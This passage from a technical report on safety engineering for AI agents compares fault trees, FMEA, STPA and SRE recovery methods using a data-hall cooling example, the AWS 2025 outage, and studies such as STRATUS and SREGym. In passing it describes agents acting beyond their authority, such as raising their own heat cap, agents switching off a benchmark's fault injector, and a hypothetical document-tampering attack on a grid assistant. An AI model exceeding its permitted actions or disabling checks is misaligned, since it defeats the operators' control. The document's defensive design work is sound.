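A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Suppose the hall overheats if the controller gives an unsafe command and the backup cooling also fails to start in time. A low sensor reading (S) or a wrong prediction (P) can cause the unsafe command. A low reading from the same sensor or a stuck relay (R) can delay the backup. The tree then reduces to

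(S or P) and (S or R) = S or (P and R).

Engineers call S alone and P and R together the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. S is the shared-sensor problem from the containment example. If wrong predictions occur once a year and the relay sticks on one demand in a thousand, engineers can also use the tree to calculate that P and R will occur together about once in a thousand years.

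FMEA and fault trees find broken parts well, but they give less help with learned components. An entry such as "network gives a wrong command" does not identify when the command is wrong. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that both methods rely on separate modules with clear purposes, whereas a controller trained to map sensor readings directly to actions has no such modules. Zeller's extended fault trees can record a limitation together with the condition that exposes it, but the analyst still has to think of that condition. Neither method prompts the analyst to consider a correct command that becomes dangerous because of what another system is doing.

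### The four steps of STPA

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method for practitioners. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands to each process and what information comes back.
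3. Go through each command and identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, then write constraints to prevent it.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a command that the process needs, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Slides published by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, give the example of a chemical reactor in which closing the water valve is unsafe while the catalyst valve is open, so the danger can't be judged from the command alone.

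### STPA in the data hall

Suppose each of the hall's three pumps can remove 100 kW of heat, and every 20 kW of surplus heat warms the air by 1 °C a minute. The cooling controller uses as few pumps as it can. The workload agent sends computing jobs to the hall where cooling is cheapest, provided the air there is below 24 °C and the heat load stays below 300 kW. The engineers chose that limit because three pumps can remove 300 kW.

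The losses to prevent are damaged servers and injured technicians. One hazard is that the hall produces more heat than the running pumps can remove, which is a state of the whole hall rather than a fault in any part of it.

In the control structure, the controller commands the pumps and receives the air temperature and current heat load. The agent commands the job scheduler and receives the temperature, heat load and cost of cooling. The two exchange no information, so the agent doesn't receive the number of running pumps and the controller gets no notice of incoming jobs.

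The analyst then checks the commands of both systems.

| Type of unsafe command | Controller: run the third pump | Agent: move a job into the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Leaves the pump off when two pumps cannot remove the heat | Leaves a job in another hall that is overheating |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Starts the pump while a technician is repairing it | Moves a job in when the running pumps cannot remove its heat |
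| Wrong time or order | Starts the pump after the air is already too warm | Moves the job before the third pump has started |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops the pump while a large job is on its way | Goes on adding jobs after the cooling has reached its limit |

The last step is to find out how these commands could arise. In this case, the missing information is enough.

| Minute | Event | Air temperature |
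|---|---|---|
| 0 | The heat load is 180 kW, so the controller stops the third pump | 23 °C |
| 1 | Cooling is now cheap here, so the agent moves in a 60 kW job | 23 °C |
| 2 | The trip starts the backup cooling, which needs four minutes | 25 °C |
| 5 | The controller makes its next decision and restarts the third pump, which needs a minute to take effect | 31 °C |
| 5.5 | The servers suffer damage | 32 °C |

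The controller correctly matched the cooling to the heat load it had measured, and the agent obeyed both its rules. The trip started on time, but the air warmed faster than the trip's designers had assumed. The total load of 240 kW was within the cap but exceeded the 200 kW that two pumps could remove. Capping the heat load, one of the remedies proposed for containment, works only if the cap is based on the capacity of the pumps that are running.

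Stopping a pump also makes the agent more likely to send a job, because it lowers the cost of cooling. Testing the two systems separately would not reveal this link, however long the tests ran.

The analysis leads to two safety constraints:

- The agent must not move a job into the hall unless the running pumps can remove the job's heat as well as the current load.
- The controller must not stop a pump that an incoming job will need.

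Both constraints are necessary. If only the agent had to check, it could find three pumps running and begin a three-minute transfer, and the controller could then stop one of them before the job arrived. A small conventional program could enforce both constraints by keeping a list of reservations. The agent would reserve 60 kW before the transfer, and the program would block any command that left the pumps unable to remove the current load plus all reservations. As with other forms of containment, engineers would need to verify only this program.

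### The AWS outage of October 2025

Conventional automation can cause this kind of accident too. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage in Northern Virginia disrupted the cloud services of Amazon Web Services (AWS) for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend, and mentions no learned component.

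A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that updates continue if one copy is lost. The outage began as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then met unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
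3. The faster Enactor then began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every network address for DynamoDB's main regional entry point and left the system in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

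Systems that used this entry point began failing to connect at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the outage continued. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them, and it had so many to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the software, and new virtual servers could start again by 5:28 am.

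The system that sends network settings to new servers then fell behind. Health checks failed on working equipment, and an automatic response took some of it out of service. Engineers switched off this response at 9:36 am.

AWS calls the original cause a latent defect, so a reliability engineer can reasonably say that the address-management system failed. But each Enactor program followed its instructions, and having several of them made the conflict possible. Whether a component failed therefore depends partly on what the analyst counts as a component. The later health checks fit Leveson's view more clearly, because the software responded as designed to equipment that had not yet received its settings.

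In STPA's terms, one Enactor applied a plan at the wrong time, and the other deleted a plan when that was hazardous. Two constraints would have prevented the deletion: an Enactor must check a plan's age at the moment it applies the plan, and it must never delete the plan in use. These are easy to write in hindsight, so the outage does not show that an analyst would have found them beforehand. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it worked on the defect and further protections. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which limits a harmful interaction without assuming that any particular part is faulty.

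Google has applied STPA to its own cloud systems. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage involving a program that reduces a service's computing quota when the service appears not to need it. The program received a usage figure that was too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota. Google had built in a delay of several weeks to let someone intervene, but the system never notified anyone of the pending change. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA has since found hundreds of hazardous scenarios in Google's systems, with each analysis taking weeks of engineering time. They do not report how many of these scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many FMEA would have found.

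### Comparisons and studies of learned systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the three methods in an experiment with 21 students, split into three equal groups. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
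|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but produced nearly twice as many requirements, and the most requirements per minute of the three methods. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems they analysed was a learned controller. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they show how the methods' output compares but not how many hazards all three missed.

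Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study, led by Leveson herself, of an aircraft wheel brake. In that study, STPA identified hazards that a standard aerospace process had omitted, particularly those involving software and people.

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the flight into phases and examined how the drone avoided trees. Its unsafe actions included failing to turn, turning when there was no obstacle, turning too late and turning too little. The drone passed a single tree in all 20 flights in still air, but in only 55% of flights in a wind of 9 metres per second and 40% at 18.

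They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is generous, because the success rate at that speed was 95% and, even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the rules allowed. They proposed retraining with more wind but did not report the results. Their method also replaces the control structure with phases of flight and experiments. It could show that the cooling controller copes badly with a sudden load, but not that the workload agent tends to create one.

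*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform hazard analyses. The control structure includes the model, the software that checks its answers, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. The analysis found that the tool might release a report with unresolved errors, and that someone could influence its conclusions by tampering with the system description. A test of the model's accuracy would miss these hazards because they arise from the system around the model.

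*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. The action may not directly compromise any component, but it can stress neighbouring systems. An analyst would need to include the document source, the operator and the neighbouring systems in the control structure to find this path.

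### The reply from reliability engineers

Reliability engineers can reply that FMEA need not stop at parts. Pan and colleagues extend it to four levels of failure in AI systems.

| Level | What can go wrong | Example in the data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Wrong predictions, drifting data, broken tools | The network underestimates how much a command will warm the air |
| Operational loop | Skipped checks, outdated memory, endless retries | The agent relies on an hour-old temperature reading |
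| Agent conduct | Actions outside the agent's authority | The agent raises its own heat cap |
| Network and governance | Misaligned incentives, dependence between agents, spreading errors | The controller's savings attract jobs that the running pumps cannot cool |

Pan and colleagues list typical causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode. They also accept Leveson's central observation that accidents can happen without a failed component. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no individual component appears to have failed.

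Some interactions can also be measured. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into three modules of a self-driving car's perception software: 2-D detection, 3-D detection and localisation, which works out the car's position. One model calculated each module's expected error rate as its baseline rate plus a contribution from recent errors in every other module. It performed better than models that treated the modules as independent. Such estimates are not yet possible for agents because field records are lacking.

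This reply answers the criticism that FMEA has no place for interactions, but it is less convincing on how to find them. "Misaligned incentives" gives an analyst of the data hall only a type of problem to look for, whereas with STPA the analyst examines each command and the circumstances that would make it unsafe. The statistical model also requires an initial error that can spread, and neither the controller nor the agent made one.

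### What still divides the two sides

STPA does not produce probabilities. Senczyszyn and colleagues call it a worst-case method and assume that any unsafe command will lead to its hazard. If an analysis finds 200 scenarios, the owner still has to decide which to fix first. Layer-of-protection analysis also needs a frequency for each dangerous event, which STPA does not supply. Berger's *STPA Guide*, published by the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions to STPA and lists the risk priority number among its keywords, which suggests that some users want a ranking.

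Supporters of STPA can answer that nobody has the data to calculate a meaningful probability that the engineers have overlooked a requirement. They also prefer to remove hazards where possible. *Beyond Normal Accidents* favours measures like decoupling systems and reducing unnecessary complexity over adding redundant parts. In the data hall, the owner could run all three pumps whenever the agent is allowed to move jobs. As long as the pumps worked, the heat load could never exceed the cooling, and nobody would need to estimate how often the controller and agent conflict. But the third pump uses electricity, and the owner needs some estimate of the risk to judge whether the protection is worth the cost.

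Each safety constraint still depends on working equipment. If the program that holds the heat reservations crashes and the pumps then accept every command, the original hazard returns. FMEA and fault trees are well suited to finding that weakness. Leveson's claim that reliability is the wrong target is therefore too strong if it leads engineers to neglect components. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes a more careful version from her book, that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

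STPA also depends heavily on the analyst. If the cooling contractor draws the control structure and leaves out the workload agent because another team runs it, the analysis will miss the conflict, even if the contractor does the remaining steps carefully. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck and proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. FMEA has a similar weakness because someone has to think of each failure mode. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is generally hard to tell whether any hazard analysis finds every cause, and suggests comparing its predictions with hazards reported over a system's lifetime.

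*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. That effort matters more when systems change often. Retraining the cooling controller leaves its list of commands unchanged, so the analyst can keep much of the table and reconsider only how the unsafe commands might arise. Giving an agent a new tool adds commands, and an agent that can run any command has no finite list to analyse. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do and also make the analysis practical, since an agent that may only move jobs between halls needs just one column in the table.

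## Recovery: keeping failures small and reversible

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of running large online services, assumes that things will break. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single computing cluster sees hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures. Site reliability engineers therefore put much of their effort into limiting how many users a failure affects and undoing its cause quickly.

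This approach is appealing for learned components because it doesn't require anyone to predict which mistakes an agent will make or collect thousands of years of test data. The agent may choose a wrong repair, provided that the repair has limited effects, a person or monitoring system detects the mistake, and the service can return to its earlier state.

### Service objectives and error budgets

A service objective is a target for how well a service should work over a period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the service may accumulate before its team slows or stops changes. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, the budget is 43.2 minutes of complete outage.

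| Service objective | Error budget over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

A partial failure uses up the budget in proportion to the share of requests that fail. With steady traffic, an hour in which one request in ten fails uses six minutes of the budget. A service that was completely down for the 14 and a half hours of the AWS outage would have used about 20 months' budget.

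The budget gives a team a rule for taking risks. While some of it remains, the team may release new software, and once it is used up, the team works on reliability instead. The same rule could govern an agent's authority. Suppose a service has 20 incidents a month, and each uses two minutes of the budget when people repair it, or 40 minutes in total. An agent repairs most incidents in one minute, but it makes one in 20 much worse, and that one uses 12 minutes. The monthly total is then 31 minutes, so the agent is still better than people despite its mistake. With two such mistakes a month, the total is 42 minutes, and the owner should go back to people.

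The stricter objectives also explain why cloud companies want automatic repair. At 99.99%, an outage may use up the month's error budget before an engineer reads the alarm.

### Staged release and blast radius

The blast radius is the part of a system that one bad action can affect. Engineers limit it with staged release. They install a change on perhaps 1% of the servers, compare those servers with the rest, and extend the change only if nothing has got worse. Otherwise they do a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier known state. Suppose a faulty change breaks every request it touches, and engineers need 20 minutes to notice and reverse it. The change uses up 20 minutes of the error budget if it was released everywhere, but only 12 seconds if it was released to 1% of the servers.

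An agent can follow the same practice by trying each repair on one server first. Staging a new version of the agent itself is harder, because incidents are much rarer than requests. If a service gets a million requests an hour, a 1% stage receives 10,000, and a fault that breaks one request in 1,000 will show up there about ten times. If an agent handles 20 incidents a month, a 10% stage gets only two. Even if the new version handles both well, its failure rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The company would learn more by replaying past incidents with the new version, or by having it suggest actions on every incident before it is allowed to act, as ENEOS did with its column controller.

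A small action can also have wide effects. Cloud applications consist of many small services that call one another, so restarting one can stall its callers. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) examined records from Alibaba and found that restarting one service typically affected eight. One restart in a hundred affected about 59 or more, and the worst affected 177. The connections between services change as engineers release features and redirect traffic, so a list of safe restarts made at installation soon goes out of date.

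Companies that already run agents seem to rely heavily on such limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that reliability remained the main obstacle to development, and that teams dealt with this by restricting agents' environments and autonomy.

### Deliberate fault injection

A team can't be sure its rollback works until it has tried one. SRE teams therefore cause failures on purpose, for instance by switching off a server while staff are ready to step in. This is the cloud equivalent of testing a safety trip. By the λT/2 formula, testing the trip monthly instead of yearly cuts the chance that a hidden fault will disable it when needed by a factor of 12. The owner of the data hall could stop a pump on a cold night, when the other two can easily carry the load, and check that the cooling controller and the workload agent respond correctly.

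A lost reply is one of the most revealing faults for an agent. Suppose the agent orders 10 extra servers, the cloud provides them, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent assumes the order failed and repeats it, so the company now has 20 extra servers. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from skill at the task, found severe duplication of this kind. Its main experiments used only two small open models and 12 groups of tasks, so they are stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs in stronger agents.

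An instruction to have 50 servers in total would be harmless if repeated. When an instruction can't be made safe to repeat, the agent can save its intention under a unique number before it acts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a scheme in which a replacement agent that finds an unfinished operation repeats it under the same number. The outside system must then return the earlier result, arrive at the same state, or force someone to resolve the difference. Jarmak tests recovery by killing the agent at five points, from before the work starts to after the result is safely stored.

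*Atomix* (2026) adds a software layer that retries failed calls, reverses their effects where possible, and filters out duplicates. It was tested on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench at each of three fault rates. The layer helped most when a call had taken effect but its reply never arrived. Ordinary retries with duplicate protection were enough for messages delivered twice. Across all faults, the simpler method of restoring a saved checkpoint solved 16 of the 30 tasks, a result statistically indistinguishable from the full layer's.

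### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

STRATUS uses four agents to repair cloud services without human intervention. The detection and diagnosis agents may only read data. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses it if necessary. The agents follow a rule called transactional no-regression, which should ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before.

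A transaction is one repair plan of at most 20 commands, and it proceeds as follows:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs the commands in order.
3. It compares the severity of the problem before and after. If the severity is the same or lower, the repair stands. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The severity of a state s is a weighted sum,

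μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service-level agreements, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent moves a faulty machine's work elsewhere to repair the machine. The severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the repair is kept. In another example, the agent installs a bad software image, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo agent then returns the system to a severity of 15.

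Reading data does not change the system, a repair is kept only if it does not raise the severity, and undoing a repair returns the system to its state before the repair. By induction, the system between transactions is never in a worse state than when the agents first detected the failure. The proof depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and no transaction exceeds the command limit.

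Exact undo is the most demanding of these. STRATUS works on Kubernetes, widely used software that continually adjusts a cloud service to match a stored description of how it should be arranged. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old description of the affected part. To undo a repair, it goes through the saved descriptions in reverse order, and Kubernetes restores each one. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data held inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

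Even with perfect undo, the guarantee covers only the states between transactions, so customers still experience the severity of 30 while the bad image is running. The guarantee also depends on what the severity formula counts. If a repair corrupts customer records without setting off an alert, the severity does not rise and the repair is not undone.

The lock that keeps other agents out does not stop engineers or conventional automation from changing the same settings. If they change them during a repair, undo will write old settings over newer ones, as the delayed Enactor did when it set off the AWS outage. A surge of customers during a repair can also raise the severity and cause the agent to reverse a change that was working.

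Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. On one of them, AIOpsLab, it repaired 9 of 13 failures, while the benchmark's own agent repaired 6 using the same model, GPT-4o. A difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The comparison with weakened versions of STRATUS is more convincing.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
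|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 13.5 minutes |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt only | 2 | 1.2 minutes |

Most of the benefit came from undoing failed attempts, because a second attempt rarely succeeded in a system that the first had already damaged. But retrying takes time. If the service were completely down throughout an average repair, three such incidents would use 40.6 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% availability objective allows.

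On ITBench, STRATUS repaired 50% of failures (9 of 18), while the benchmark's own agent repaired about 9%. Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems the simulated fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the failing part of the service. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk, so the ITBench score is weak evidence of how well STRATUS repairs such faults.

### Microreboot: seven permitted actions

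STRATUS lets an agent try a wide range of commands and reverses the bad ones. Bindschaedler's design instead allows the agent to propose only seven kinds of action. It builds on microreboot, an older technique in which engineers restart only the smallest failing part of an application.

| Action | Purpose | How the system recovers if the action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Clear a temporary fault | Run the restart again |
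| Drain | Move traffic away from a service | Restore the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Return traffic after a drain | Drain again |
| Circuit break | Stop calls to an unstable service | Return to the default |
| Rate limit | Cap the number of requests | Remove the cap |
| Scale | Add or remove copies of a service | Remove or add the same number |
| Roll back configuration | Undo a wrong setting | Restore the previous configuration |

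Before any proposed action runs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks that the agent has permission, that the target belongs to the group of services involved in the failure, and that the action does not conflict with another repair in progress. The kernel also limits how often the agent may act. If it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent may revise the plan up to three times. A second agent reviews each plan the kernel accepts. The kernel blocks irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, unless a human operator authorises them separately. Unlike Simplex, the design has no trusted controller to take over when the kernel rejects a plan.

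The kernel relies on a conventional program to identify the services a failure involves. The program uses traces, which are records of the calls each request made. On a test application with known connections, it included no false dependencies but missed 6% of the true ones. If engineers record only half the traces, it finds only 46% of the connections. Bindschaedler considers it more dangerous for the group of identified services to be too small than too large, and the kernel cannot correct a group that is too small.

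In the experiments, an action counted as harmful if error rates or delays rose by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds. All the agents used GPT-4.

| What the agent could do | Harm in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harm in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | 77% | 27 of 30 incidents |
| Propose the seven actions | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| Propose the seven actions, with a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 |

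The difference between unrestricted and restricted agents is too large to be chance. However, even with zero harmful outcomes in 50 incidents, the true rate of harm could be as high as 7%. Shorter disruptions did not count as harm, and the comparison was with the minute before the agent acted, when the service may already have been failing. A repair that prolonged an outage without making it more severe would therefore count as harmless. The live tests used two small applications with light traffic.

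The restriction makes little difference to speed, but the language model adds about 13 seconds of processing time. With the agent, services that receive outside traffic recovered in 73 seconds, compared with 75 under Kubernetes' automatic restart. Internal services took 23 seconds with the agent, compared with about ten under Kubernetes. For internal services, the owner would do better to let the automatic restart run first and call the agent only if the restart fails.

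Limiting the agent to seven actions also limits what it can repair. None of them can replace a failed disk or fix a bug in the code. Bindschaedler suggests that engineers could combine typed actions with undo like that in STRATUS. The two address different mistakes, since the kernel stops an agent from acting on the wrong service, while undo reverses a permitted action that turned out badly.

### How well agents repair live systems

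Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built *SREGym*, a harder test of 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. They criticise AIOpsLab and ITBench for putting a single fault, usually in an application, into an otherwise quiet system. Some of those faults came from a program that an agent could find and switch off, so SREGym hides that program. It also adds faults in hardware and operating systems, combinations of faults, and harmless disturbances as noise. An agent must explain the cause and then repair the service. A repair succeeds only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

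Each agent attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without. The table gives results without noise. "Both" means the agent diagnosed and repaired the failure in the same run.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both | Both, 34 problems from older benchmarks | Both, 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
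| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

Across all conditions, diagnosis succeeded in 38.1–72.6% of runs and repair in 40.4–78.5%. Noise reduced every agent's diagnosis score because the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In some runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

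The new kinds of failure were much harder. In one problem, a disk occasionally returned read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application every time, and no agent proposed checking the disk in any run. In another kind of problem, a brief shortage of computing power set off a flood of repeated requests that continued after the shortage ended. No agent identified both the system limit and the application setting that together kept the flood going. STPA is used to find such interactions, which the agents missed even when they had an actual failure to examine.

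Agents still repaired 22–62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. Some recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. An SRE team would consider this reasonable, since restoring service matters more during an outage than explaining it. But it depends on the agent being able to try several repairs safely. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

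Sonnet 4.6 produced the diagnosis scores by working through a checklist. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled answers, but it also powered two of the four agents.

Newer models have been scored on a related test, ITBench. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched a version of it with IBM in May 2026, on which Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. Models only have to identify the parts of the system that caused the failure, and they lose marks for wrong additions, so the scores are not comparable with SREGym's. They suggest that diagnosis was still a weakness in stronger models that spring. Cost varied far more than quality. Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per task, while the small open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37% for $0.14.

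A company would still need evidence from its own cloud. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) reviewed research on the reliability of cloud and related systems. Of the 1,003 studies whose setting was clear from the abstract, only 15.8% used production data or real deployments.

### A pilot with network agents

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the commands available to an agent affect its reliability. They gave the same model the same task on a simulated telecommunications network and changed only the interface. One interface was a raw shell, which let the agent enter any command on each device. The other was a typed interface, in which the agent stated the service it wanted and conventional software made the changes, checked them and reversed them if they failed.

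The main task was to add, move and remove sites on one customer's live network. The raw-shell agent failed all six runs, and the typed agent succeeded in all six, using three steps instead of 40. When the researchers injected faults into a simpler task, the raw-shell agent failed all four runs and the typed agent succeeded in all four. On the simpler task without faults, the raw-shell agent succeeded in four of 20 runs, and the agent with the best restricted command interface succeeded in 11 of 20.

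Six runs per interface are few, but a result of zero against six is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). The cause is less clear, because the typed interface combined a simpler language, automatic reversal and a great deal of prior engineering, and under faults it also had less need to observe the disturbed network. Bracciale and colleagues say the pilot cannot separate these factors.

No agent damaged another customer's service, even with the raw shell. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents giving up when they failed, and partly to the network, which kept each customer's traffic separate. The network's role supports the SRE emphasis on limiting blast radius, because the isolation would have worked however badly the agent behaved. But the sample is too small to show that damage is rare. Twenty runs without damage are compatible with a damage rate of 14%, and demonstrating the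 researchers' target of about one in 100,000 would take some 300,000 such runs.

### Damage that rollback does not repair

All these methods assume that the earlier state is still available and that returning to it removes the harm. Neither is true of a data leak. If an agent opens a customer database to the internet, a rollback closes it within seconds, but anyone who has copied the records still has them. The service may have answered every request correctly, in which case the error budget shows no loss. An owner who gave the agent more freedom whenever some budget remained would be using a measure that doesn't count leaks, the worst outcome.

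Rollback also requires a surviving backup. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same permissions gave access to both the main data and the recovery data. A warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce those permissions, so the owner has to keep the backups under a separate account that the agent can't use, much as a safety trip needs its own sensor.

In a plant, recovery must finish before equipment is damaged. In the data hall, software has only two minutes to detect the worst command and start the backup cooling, whereas an average STRATUS repair on AIOpsLab took 13.5 minutes. Reversing the command after that would restore the valve setting but would not repair the servers. The severity check would also have to use the air temperature and its rate of change, because a count of failed servers would show no problem until the damage occurred. For physical equipment, undo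 is therefore useful for mistakes that develop slowly, such as a setting that wastes electricity, but fast-developing mistakes still need a conventional trip.

A repair can also fail because the harm continues after the setting that caused it is corrected. In SREGym's flood of repeated requests, the application received 3,000 requests a second, gave up on each connection after a twentieth of a second, and allowed up to 30 retries. Once every request timed out, the requests from a single second could generate 90,000 retries. The flood continued after the original shortage ended, just as the AWS outage continued after engineers had restored the missing addresses. An agent that restarts services during a retry flood may lengthen the outage, because each restart causes more timeouts and therefore more retries. It would first have to reduce the load, for instance with the rate limit in Bindschaedler's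 list, and then bring the traffic back gradually.

The SRE approach therefore works best for actions that affect a small part of the system, show their effects quickly and can be reversed by a tested procedure. For these actions, an error budget is a sensible limit, and the owner can let the agent learn from ordinary failures. For other actions, the owner needs to use the methods in the earlier sections to prevent the action or show that it will be very rare.

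Engineers have to sort actions into these classes by target as well as by command. Restarting a server that stores no data is harmless to repeat, but restarting the only server that holds the latest orders in memory loses those orders. Engineers also have to reclassify an action when a software update makes its target hold data that the action could erase.

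## Whether redundant AI agents fail independently

An agent's owner could require a second agent to approve an irreversible action before the first one takes it. The second agent will catch most of the first one's errors if the two make mistakes in different cases, and a vote among several mediocre agents can be dependable for the same reason. Most of this benefit disappears when the agents make mistakes in the same cases.

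Much of the disagreement between the views depends on whether redundant agents fail independently. If they do, a statistician can test each agent separately and multiply the failure rates, and an engineer who favours containment can count the second agent as another layer of protection. System-safety engineers distrust multiplying the rates, partly because of an experiment that Nancy Leveson helped run in the 1980s.

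### The arithmetic of shared failures

If two agents each fail in 5% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Hardware engineers seldom assume that redundant parts fail independently, because a single cause can disable several of them, which is called a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that also disable its partners. If two agents each fail in 5% of cases and β is 30%, shared causes make both fail in 1.5% of cases. Separate causes make each agent fail in another 3.5%, and these failures coincide in 0.035 × 0.035, or about 0.12%, of cases.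 Both agents therefore fail together in about 1.6% of cases, and adding more agents can't bring this rate below 1.5%.

The beta-factor model doesn't explain why separately built agents would share failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide an explanation, which is that some cases are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that an agent, picked at random from all those that developers might have built, fails on a particular case. Two agents picked separately both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaging over all cases gives

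P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate at which both agents would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each agent fails on half of the hard cases and none of the others. Each agent still fails in 5% of cases, but both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of cases. This is ten times the independent rate of 0.25%, even though the agents share no code and their developers had no contact.

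| Assumption | Both of two agents fail | At least two of three agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 30% of failures shared (beta-factor model) | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| One case in ten is hard, and each agent fails on half of these | 2.5% | 5% |

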